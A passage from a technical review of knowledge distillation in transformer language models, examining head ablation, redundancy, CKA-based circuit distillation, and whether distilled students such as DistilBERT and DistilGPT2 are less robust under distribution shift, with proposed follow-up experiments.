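1. Find the heads that matter for the task, using activation or path patching.
2. Mean-ablate each of these heads in turn, in both models, and record the accuracy that remains.
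3. Pair each student head with the teacher head whose ablation has the most similar effect.
4. Train only the student's circuit heads, on the teacher's answers and on the similarity between paired heads.

Step 3 uses the following effects, where $P_s$ is the intact student's accuracy, and $P_s(h_s)$ and $P_t(h_t)$ are the accuracies of the student and teacher after losing one head:

$$\Delta_s(h_s) = P_s - P_s(h_s), \qquad \Delta_t(h_t) = P_s - P_t(h_t)$$

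The method matches each student head to the teacher head that minimises $|\Delta_s(h_s) - \Delta_t(h_t)|$. Both effects are measured from the student's baseline, which cancels in the subtraction, so the method pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models with similar accuracy. On entity tracking, the 3B student starts at 0.72 and the teacher at 0.85, so a student head whose removal has no effect would pair best with a teacher head whose removal lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points. Measuring each drop from the model's own baseline would avoid this mismatch, but a teacher head with a good backup would still look unimportant.

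Step 4 needs a way to compare heads from models of different widths. Wadhwa and colleagues use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which asks whether two heads treat the same pairs of prompts as similar. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the outputs of the student and teacher head on $m$ prompts, with one row per prompt. The tables of similarities between prompts are $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, and the matrix $H$ centres them by subtracting averages:

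$$\text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{(m-1)^2}$$

$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

CKA is 1 when the two tables have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. Training minimises the usual loss on the teacher's answers plus a penalty for each pair of heads:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{pairs}} (1 - \text{CKA}), \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

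The next table shows accuracy on entity tracking. "Circuit" means that only the student's circuit heads remain active, with all other heads mean-ablated.

| Training | 1B, whole model | 1B, circuit | 3B, whole model | 3B, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Arithmetic, without the teacher | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
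| Teacher's probabilities, all weights | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| The same, with whole layers matched | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| The same, with paired heads matched | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| The same, with randomly paired heads matched | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Circuit distillation (second-last row) beats ordinary distillation, but its lead over training on the teacher's probabilities is only 0.01 for the 1B student. On theory of mind, circuit distillation reached 0.64 and 0.65, while training on the teacher's probabilities reached 0.61 and 0.63. Its advantage over matching whole layers was statistically significant in three of four cases, the exception being the 3B student on theory of mind. Pairing heads at random left both students worse than before training, so the choice of heads matters.

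The students trained only on arithmetic did as well as the circuit-distilled 1B student and slightly better than the 3B one. Wadhwa and colleagues included this training because earlier work found that it strengthens entity tracking. A student can therefore make this improvement without a teacher, although the arithmetic training is an imperfect control because it used different data and could change all the weights.

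### Does imitation concentrate the work?

These results offer some evidence that distillation didn't concentrate the task in fewer heads when the student's size was fixed. Before training, the 3B student's circuit alone scored 0.02 less than the whole model. The gap was 0.07 after ordinary distillation and 0.08 after arithmetic training. For the 1B student, the gap grew from 0.03 to 0.09 or 0.10 with distillation and to 0.08 with arithmetic training. In both students, most of the improvement therefore depended on heads outside the original circuit, and training without the teacher had a similar effect to distillation.

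Circuit distillation left a smaller gap, of 0.03 or 0.04, and made the paired heads more important. Wadhwa and colleagues patched heads in the 1B student and measured the relative change in the log-probability of the right answer, where a more negative number means a more important head. The average for the paired heads was −0.021 before training, −0.041 after circuit distillation, and −0.026 after training on the teacher's answers alone. A training method can therefore nearly double a model's dependence on certain heads without changing its size. The student also got better at the task, which may account for part of the increase.

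The student's paired heads also became more like the teacher's. Their average CKA rose from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone. For three pairs of heads that fetch the box's contents, the student's attention to the right object rose from 0.37 to 0.56.

None of these experiments measure redundancy, because they don't compare removing heads one at a time with removing them together. If anything, circuit distillation may make a student's performance drop more when a paired head is removed. A developer who wants redundancy in the student would have to include the teacher's backup heads among those to match, using prompts or ablations that activate them.

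### Matching attention matrices

A simpler way to transfer a teacher's internal behaviour is to match its attention weights. *Compressing Visual-linguistic Model via Knowledge Distillation* (2021) does this in the last layer. If $A_{i,j}$ is the attention distribution of head $j$ at token $i$, and $D$ measures the difference between two distributions, the loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} \propto \sum_i \sum_j D\big(A^{\text{teacher}}_{i,j},\, A^{\text{student}}_{i,j}\big)$$

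This pairs heads by index, so both layers need the same number of heads. It could preserve the attention pattern of a duplicate head, but it doesn't constrain what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. It also does little to preserve a backup head that changes its attention only after another head is removed, because the teacher is intact during training.

In experiments from 2025 with GPT-2 as the teacher, researchers trained students on 10,000 to 5 million sentences. Matching the teacher's output scores greatly reduced the data the students needed. Matching its attention matrices helped little, even on tests of syntax, where the researchers had expected the most benefit. The teacher's outputs apparently contain most of what a student needs to learn syntax. However, two students can do equally well on such tests and differ in how many heads they could lose without performing worse,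 so these experiments don't show whether attention matching preserves redundancy.

### Dropping heads or layers during training

If models become robust to losing heads by practising without them, developers could switch heads off at random during training. A toy calculation shows why this should spread the work. Suppose head $i$ adds $a_i$ to a score that should equal $t$. Training switches off each head with probability $p$ and multiplies the others by $1/(1-p)$, which keeps the average unchanged. The expected squared error is then

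$$\Big(t - \sum_i a_i\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i a_i^2$$

The first term depends only on the total, and the second is smallest when the heads share that total equally. With $t = 4$ and $p = 0.1$, the second term is 1.78 for one head that adds 4, 0.89 for two heads that each add 2, and 0.44 for four heads that each add 1. Head dropout should therefore encourage duplicates. Dropping whole layers might also encourage backups, since later layers would learn from inputs that lack an earlier layer's contribution.

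Real heads interact and language models don't minimise squared error, so this is a prediction rather than evidence. The earlier dropout findings don't show whether it holds, because ordinary dropout zeroes individual activations rather than whole heads.

A direct test would be to distil two students the same way, except that only one is trained with head dropout, and then remove heads from both, one at a time and together. If the student trained with head dropout performed as well as the other and depended less on single heads, heavy reliance on single heads wouldn't be an unavoidable result of distillation or small size.

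### What can the alignment score select for?

Haskins and Adams suggest using their alignment score to choose between students that perform about equally well. The score combines the similarity $S$ of matched components with how closely their influences agree. It can't measure concentration because it divides each ablation effect by the largest one in the same model.

A teacher might have two duplicate heads, where removing either one lowers performance by 50%, while its student has a single head whose removal lowers performance by 100%. Dividing each head's effect by the largest effect in its model gives all three heads an influence of 1. Several teacher heads can match the same student head, so both duplicates match the student's single head. If all three write in the same direction, $S$ is 1 and these heads get a perfect score of 1, even though the student has lost the duplicate. Without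 the division, the influences would be 0.5 for each teacher head and 1 for the student head, and the score would be 0.5.

Any component whose removal helps the model gets an influence score of zero, the same as an idle component. The score therefore doesn't show whether a student has kept its teacher's counteracting components. It also can't detect dormant backups, because it uses only single ablations.

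In practice, the score seems to depend mostly on similar activations, since most components have almost no influence in either model. Haskins and Adams confirmed that adding noise to the student's activations lowers the score, which levels off at about 0.2. But a mismatched pair, GPT-2 small and DistilBERT, still scored 0.765. GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2 scored 0.945, only 0.18 higher. They also scored 0.918 on indirect object identification and 0.940 on word sequences, two tasks on which DistilGPT2 ranks the wrong answer above the right one.

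The exact score also depends on how it is calculated. Haskins and Adams tried nine combinations of matching and scaling rules, and the score for the GPT-2 pair ranged from 0.812 to 0.948. The Llama pair always came first and the BERT pair last. However, the original rules gave the GPT-2 pair 0.865 in this test and 0.945 in the main results. That difference is larger than the gap between the GPT-2 and BERT pairs in the main results.

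The score is also a poor way to compare an ordinary student with a random-start one. It measures how similar two heads are by the cosine between their average activations. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that such cosines aren't inherently meaningful across networks, because each network's axes are arbitrary. A student that starts with copied weights has roughly the same axes as its teacher, but a random-start student could do the same computation along different axes and score lower for that reason alone. CKA would reduce this problem because its value stays the same when the axes are rotated.

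## Do distilled models fail more under distribution shift, and are their heads the reason?

A model that loses most of its performance when a single head is removed might also fail more easily on unfamiliar inputs. Haskins and Adams conclude that students are less robust to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use, because they rely on fewer components. They infer this from the larger drops after ablation rather than measuring it, and they cite *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) as evidence of how students behave. We therefore need to check whether students lose more under shift and, if they do, whether their heads are the reason.

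### A larger loss or a lower score?

A student that does worse than its teacher on unfamiliar inputs may simply do worse on everything. Suppose a teacher gets 90% of familiar questions right and 80% of unfamiliar ones. Student A gets 80% and 70%, and student B gets 90% and 70%. Both students score 70% on the unfamiliar questions, but A has lost 10 points to the shift, just like its teacher, and B has lost 20. The quantity that matters for fragility is the extra loss:

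$$\text{extra loss} = (S_{\text{familiar}} - S_{\text{shifted}}) - (T_{\text{familiar}} - T_{\text{shifted}})$$

Here $S$ and $T$ are the scores of student and teacher. The extra loss is 0 for A and 10 points for B.

The choice of scale can change the answer. If each question has two options, guessing gives 50%, so the teacher keeps 30 of its 40 points above chance (75%) and student A keeps 20 of 30 (67%). On that scale, A looks slightly more fragile than its teacher.

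### What did Hendrycks and colleagues measure?

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned models on one kind of text and tested them on another. They concluded that distillation can reduce robustness, but DistilBERT was the only distilled model they tested. They didn't test corrupted inputs, although Haskins and Adams cite them on both distribution shifts and corruptions.

The result they point to comes from ReCoRD, a reading test with questions about news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers:

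| Training text | Test text | DistilBERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | CNN | 45.0 | 53.2 |
| CNN | Daily Mail | 34.8 | 46.7 |
| Daily Mail | Daily Mail | 36.7 | 48.2 |
| Daily Mail | CNN | 43.9 | 51.8 |

DistilBERT loses 10.2 points when moved from CNN to the Daily Mail and BERT loses about 6.5, but the extra loss of almost 4 points may not come from the shift itself. In the other direction, both models do better on the unfamiliar text, DistilBERT by 7.2 points and BERT by 3.6. The Daily Mail questions are probably just harder, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

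We can remove the difference in difficulty by keeping the test text fixed and changing the training text. On Daily Mail questions, training on CNN instead of the Daily Mail lowers DistilBERT's score by 1.9 points and BERT's by 1.5. On CNN questions, training on the Daily Mail instead of CNN lowers their scores by 1.1 and 1.4 points. The average drops are almost the same, so DistilBERT is hardly more sensitive than BERT to the change of source on this test, although it is weaker, especially on hard questions.

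The other two tasks gave opposite results. One is MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Both models were trained on telephone conversations. DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 77.5% on telephone conversations to 75.6% on letters and 76.0% on face-to-face conversations, while BERT's went from 81.4% to 82.3% and 80.8%. DistilBERT's change was therefore 2.8 points worse than BERT's on letters and about 1 point worse on face-to-face conversations. We can't separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test text, because every model was trained on the telephone data.

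On Yelp restaurant reviews, the student did better when the models were trained on one cuisine and tested on another. Averaged over all 12 changes of cuisine, DistilBERT's accuracy rose by 0.55 points and BERT's fell by 0.8. Each cuisine is used equally often for training and testing, so differences in difficulty between cuisines cancel out.

DistilBERT was clearly worse than BERT at detecting unfamiliar text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews, tested them on other kinds of text and treated low confidence as a sign that a text was unfamiliar. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts, DistilBERT wrongly flagged 42.5% of ordinary reviews, compared with 33.0% for BERT, and it did worse on all five kinds of unfamiliar text. But RoBERTa, a larger undistilled model that often performed best on shifted inputs, wrongly flagged 43.0%, so recognising an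 unfamiliar input is evidently a separate ability from answering it correctly.

### Do small models need a teacher to be fragile?

*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) used harder shifts and, more usefully, undistilled models of the same size. Its test sets are built so that shortcuts fail. For example, a model trained on MNLI might learn that two sentences with many words in common usually agree. HANS consists of 30,000 artificial sentence pairs on which shortcuts like this fail. For FEVER, where the model checks a claim against evidence, the paper used two "symmetric" test sets, on which a model can't succeed by relying only on telltale words in the claim.

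They calculated how much accuracy a model loses as a share of its ordinary accuracy, then divided by BERT's loss:

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{(F_{\text{ordinary}} - F_{\text{shifted}})/F_{\text{ordinary}} \text{ for the small model}}{(F_{\text{ordinary}} - F_{\text{shifted}})/F_{\text{ordinary}} \text{ for BERT}}$$

A value above 1 means the small model loses a larger share than BERT. The last column averages this value over three tasks, the third of which is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. All models except BERT have six layers and 66 million parameters.

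| Model | Distilled? | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | no | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 and 64.5 | 1 |
| DistilBERT | yes | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 and 60.4 | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | yes | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 and 60.7 | 1.162 |
| First six layers of BERT | no | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 and 60.4 | 1.155 |
| Six layers trained from scratch | no | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 and 62.6 | 1.130 |

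DistilBERT scored 1.9 points lower than BERT on MNLI but 8.6 points lower on HANS, so its loss on HANS is larger than its lower MNLI score would explain. Du and colleagues note that the distilled models have the largest gaps and conclude that compression plays a significant part.

The undistilled models suggest that distillation itself adds little. They are close to two of the controls that the last section asked for. The model trained from scratch already has a relative gap of 1.130, which is at least four-fifths of the excess over BERT in either distilled model. The model made from BERT's first six layers is within 0.01 of both students. (It isn't a perfect match for DistilBERT, which started from alternate layers rather than the first six and had much more training afterwards.)

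Distillation may still hurt robustness on FEVER, where the model trained from scratch beats DistilBERT by 2.8 and 2.2 points on the symmetric tests but by only 1.3 on the ordinary one. The HANS results are inconclusive because all four small models score within about 2 points of the 50% expected from guessing. The scores are averages over three runs, with no measure of how much the runs varied.

Size isn't a complete explanation either. Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT lost about as much performance under shift as smaller ones. But their shifts were milder, and all their models were at least as large as the ones discussed here, except ALBERT, which shares weights between layers.

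### Which cues does a student learn?

Distillation could make a student fragile if the student learns a shortcut to the teacher's answers. Suppose two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the distillation data. A teacher that outputs $x_1$ and a student that outputs $x_2$ then agree, so the distillation loss is zero, but the student is wrong on inputs where the features differ.

Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, tested this with artificial data in which they could add or remove each cue. Teacher and student had the same architecture, so the student's size couldn't explain any difference between them. In the image experiment, each picture contained up to three cues to its class: a photograph, an image of clothing and a box of random pixels whose position indicated the class. The researchers trained teachers and students on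 every combination of these cues, then tested which ones the student used.

When both training sets contained the box, the student learned to use it with almost 100% accuracy and ignored the photograph. The teacher had the same weakness, so distillation did not add this shortcut. Students could also learn a cue that their teacher had never seen. If the box appeared in both training sets and the clothing only in the student's, the teacher could label the pictures from the box, and the student could learn from those labels that the clothing also predicted the class.

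The other experiment trained models, including a small transformer, on strings of bits. The correct label depended on whether a certain group of bits contained an odd number of ones, and a control bit determined which group. The teacher learned only this hard rule. In some of the student's training examples, a shorter group of bits gave the same answer, so the student could use it as a shortcut. The student still learned the hard rule unless every example contained the shortcut, but learning took longer as the shortcut became more common.

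Wu and colleagues also tried losses that constrain more than the outputs. Jacobian matching compares how the two models' outputs would change if the input changed slightly. With $J_t(x)$ and $J_s(x)$ as the tables of these slopes for teacher and student, it adds the penalty

$$\|J_s(x) - J_t(x)\|_2^2$$

In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the teacher's slopes are (1, 0) and the student's are (0, 1), so the penalty captures a difference that isn't visible in their outputs. In the image experiments, the penalty had a subtle effect, making students somewhat less likely to learn cues that their teacher didn't use. With the bit strings, it helped a simple feedforward student learn the hard rule faster.

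A contrastive loss trained the student's last internal layer to carry the same information as the teacher's. This brought the student's outputs closest to the teacher's and suppressed the box when only one training set contained it, but it lowered accuracy by around 40%. Wu and colleagues think longer training might remove this drop.

Haskins and Adams cite these experiments as evidence that distillation leads students to rely on spurious cues. Distillation did have this effect in some settings, but the outcome depended heavily on what the distillation data contained. Wu and colleagues didn't examine attention heads, and they suggest that future work look for the circuits behind each cue.

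### Newer students

Studies from 2026 also find that the effect of distillation depends on the teacher and the training method. Many of them use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers during training and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each token. The student is usually already a capable model, so it is useful to compare it with its earlier self as well as with the teacher. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) distinguishes between failing to acquire the teacher's gains on unfamiliar tasks and losing abilities the student had before distillation.

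Distillation sometimes improves a student on tasks outside its training domain. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a strong model only on maths, with a smaller maths expert as its teacher. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's score from 38.9 to 54.4, above the teacher's 51.8, and a modified form raised it to 56.5. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the ordinary form lowered the student's score from 26.3 to 25.9, while the modified form raised it to 27.0.

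*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports two failures that show how much can depend on the loss and the teacher. The students, versions of Qwen3-4B, had to look up numbers and combine them in steps. On facts held out from its training, one student followed every step correctly but looked up the wrong numbers, such as 0135 instead of 8135. Changing the direction of the KL divergence, with the same teacher, fixed the lookups. Another student recalled every number but worked through a branching problem from left to right, because its teacher had never learned to handle branches. Using a different teacher and reversing the KL divergence fixed this error. These are individual examples rather than success rates, but in each case a student of the same size solved the problem after different training.

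*aiXamine* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect reasoning models distilled only on teacher-written text to be fragile. The argument is that such training makes the student too confident and its decision boundaries too steep, so a small change to the input causes a large change in the output probabilities. But steepness alone doesn't produce wrong answers. Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten would make it far more confident without changing its top choice on any input. For the argument to work, the boundary must also move closer to typical inputs.

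Overconfidence could still stop a student from detecting inputs outside its knowledge, as with DistilBERT's false alarms. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models refused only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended. The study compares these models with ordinary instruction-tuned models rather than with their teachers, so the low refusal rate may come from the teachers.

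Model size is also associated with large differences in robustness. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models a partly finished chain of reasoning containing a mathematical error. Accuracy fell by 56% for Gemma 3 4B and 58% for Ministral 3B, compared with 7% for GPT 5.2 and 3% for Qwen3 235B. These models also differ in many other ways, including their training.

Developers can also use distillation to make a student more robust. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods, such as choosing a robust teacher, averaging several of them, or having the student imitate the teacher on inputs designed to fool either model. But Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, report that more robust teachers often fail to make image classifiers more resistant to attacks and sometimes make them less so. If the teacher is confident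 about examples that are too hard for the student, the student memorises noise to match it. Teachers that are uncertain about those examples do less harm.

Across these studies, extra fragility under distribution shift is a real risk for distilled models, but not all of them show it. The clearest extra losses are on tests designed to make shortcuts fail, where small undistilled models lose nearly as much.

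### Why robustness to ablation may not carry over

For one pair of models, we have results from both head ablations and a change of input on closely related tasks. When the number sequences described earlier were switched from digits to words, DistilGPT2 lost over 3 logits more than GPT-2 small. In the BERT pair, the student lost 1.8 logits and the teacher 1.3. Ordinary text contains plenty of number words, so the switch changes the form of the task more than it moves the input away from the training data. Still, their explanation predicts this sort of result.

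We don't know whether the student fails on words because its few important heads stop working or for another reason, such as an MLP that never learned which word comes after "six". Haskins and Adams must have ablated every component on the word sequences too, since their alignment score requires it, but they report only the score.

Ablation is also a particular kind of damage. It takes a head's signal away, whereas an unfamiliar input may lead the head to write a wrong signal at full strength. A made-up example shows the difference. The numbers are logit differences, and a misled head supports the wrong answer as strongly as it normally supports the right one:

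| Arrangement | Normal input | One main head removed | Misleading input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head adding 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| The same head, with a backup that adds 3 only when it is silent | 4 | 3 | −4 |
| Two duplicates adding 2 each, both reading the same cue | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Two heads adding 2 each, reading different cues, one of them misleading | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| One head adding 4, with a counterweight that cancels 70% of it | 1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |

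The backup head adds 3 logits when the main head is ablated but nothing on the misleading input, because the main head is still writing and the backup stays inactive. Duplicate heads that read the same cue fail together, so only heads that read different cues give any protection here. Ablating one head can't distinguish between these two cases. The counterweight weakens a wrong signal as much as a right one.

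There is evidence of this problem in GPT-2 small's backup heads. L10H6 contributes more when the name movers are removed, but it showed no clear response when Ahmad and colleagues made two of them carry the signal for the wrong name.

Some distribution shifts resemble ablation. A head that detects digits may write almost nothing when numbers are spelled out, and a backup head that still recognises the sequence could then help. Ablation results are more plausible evidence about robustness to shift in such cases. A model that depends on one head can still be robust if that head reads a cue that stays reliable.

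### Does pruning heads make shifted inputs harder?

Du and colleagues also pruned heads from BERT without distilling it. During fine-tuning on MNLI, they removed the 28 least important of its 144 heads, and they repeated this to get three pruned models. These models scored between 84.0% and 84.2% on ordinary MNLI questions, compared with 84.2% for the full model. On HANS, accuracy fell from 59.8% to between 53.7% and 55.5%. Chance on HANS is 50%, so the pruned models lost roughly half of BERT's advantage over guessing.

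Heads that seem dispensable on familiar inputs can therefore matter on unfamiliar ones. This supports part of the argument that having fewer heads makes a model less robust, but it doesn't show that the lost heads were backups or duplicates. They may have carried information that is rarely needed in MNLI but often needed in HANS. Removing the smallest 20% of individual weights also lowered HANS accuracy to 55.5%, with no loss on MNLI, so a model can become less robust without losing any whole heads.

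Du and colleagues found that pruned models do especially badly on hard examples. The gap between easy and hard MNLI examples grew from 16.1 points with 40% of the weights removed to 22.7 points with 85% removed. For distillation, they soften the student's training targets according to each example's difficulty, and they report that this improves results on shifted inputs without hurting accuracy on ordinary inputs. If so, at least some of the fragility comes from how the student learns rather than from how many heads it has.

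### Do heads help a model recover from corrupted inputs?

Garg and Beck (2026) ran the nearest direct test in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, where they ablated heads while a model processed damaged input. They trained small transformers without MLPs on error-free arithmetic sequences such as "2, 4, 6, 8". The models could often still predict the next number when some of the earlier numbers were wrong.

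Their main model has 10 layers of 8 heads. They ablated four, six or all eight heads in one layer at a time and averaged the accuracy over the ten layers:

| Share of numbers replaced with 0 | No heads ablated | 4 heads | 6 heads | 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.953 |
| 30% | 0.670 | 0.683 | 0.653 | 0.650 |
| 50% | 0.226 | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.225 |

Ablating the heads made little difference, even across a whole layer. Garg and Beck conclude that recovery depends on what accumulates in the residual stream rather than on any one specialised head.

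An average over ten layers could hide one essential layer, but it limits how low that layer's result can be. With 10% of the numbers replaced and all eight heads ablated, the average was 0.953, so no layer's result can be below 0.53, even if the other nine were perfect. The limit is looser at higher corruption rates. With 30% of the numbers replaced, one layer could have fallen to 0.47 if the other nine stayed at 0.670.

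The ablation was also mild. The researchers made each head attend equally to every position it could see, so the head still copied information but no longer favored some positions over others. A head that already spreads its attention widely would barely change.

More importantly, ablating one layer leaves 72 heads in the other nine. This model has no MLPs, and the last position can learn about earlier numbers only through attention, so some of its heads must move that information. The result is consistent with plenty of redundancy between layers. It doesn't show whether a model with less redundancy would recover less often, which the claim about students requires. Ablating heads in several layers at once would be more informative.

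Garg and Beck also studied five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but they didn't ablate heads or compare a student with its teacher. Using the model's internal state after the first layer, a simple classifier could partly predict whether the model would fail (mean ROC-AUC 0.78). The prompts were corrupted by different amounts, so the classifier may partly be detecting how badly damaged each prompt is. The result is therefore only tentative evidence that the outcome is often decided before most heads have run.

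Training made a much bigger difference than ablation. After fine-tuning on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted, the corruption level at which the 10-layer model's accuracy fell to 50% rose from 40% to 90%. Its accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed (0.999 before, 0.997 after). The number of heads did not change, though fine-tuning may have changed how the computation is divided among them. Similar fine-tuning generally helped Llama-3-8B too, but how much depended on the task and the kind of corruption.

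### Linking heads to failures in one pair

GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2 would be a good pair for a direct test, because both can continue number sequences and their main heads on that task are already known. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Change the prompts without changing the right answer, for example by replacing one early number with an unrelated one or writing the numbers as words. Use prompts on which the two models start with similar logit differences, and measure the student's extra loss.
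2. Record what the next-number heads (L9H1 in the teacher and L4H1 in the student) write on the changed prompts. A direct effect near zero means that the head has gone silent, and a negative one means that it supports the wrong answer.
3. Run the changed prompts again with one main head's output restored from the original prompt, and measure how much of the loss this recovers. The original and changed prompts must have the same number of tokens, so that their positions match.
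4. Make the teacher more concentrated by disabling heads that share the work, such as L4H10, until removing a main head costs it about as much as it costs the student. Then repeat step 1.

Step 3 can identify where a failure passes through the model, but not always where it begins. Restoring L4H1 might correct the answer even if L4H1 failed only because it received the wrong number from an earlier head. Restoring the numeral detector and the numeral mover first would help, as would restoring MLPs and randomly chosen heads for comparison.

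Step 4 tests whether concentration makes models fragile. Disabling heads will probably also lower the teacher's score on ordinary prompts, so the experiment needs a control teacher that is damaged by the same amount, but in heads that don't share the work. If concentration does make models fragile, the concentrated teacher's score should drop more under shift than the control's, and its drop should be closer to the student's than the original teacher's was. If both damaged teachers' scores drop by the same amount, the student's extra drop probably has another cause, such as weaker MLPs or less knowledge of number words.

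The result could depend on the kind of shift. A spare head should help most on prompts where the main head has stopped contributing, as measured in step 2, and least on prompts where the main head strongly promotes the wrong number. Averaging over both kinds of prompt could hide a real effect, so the analysis should treat them separately.
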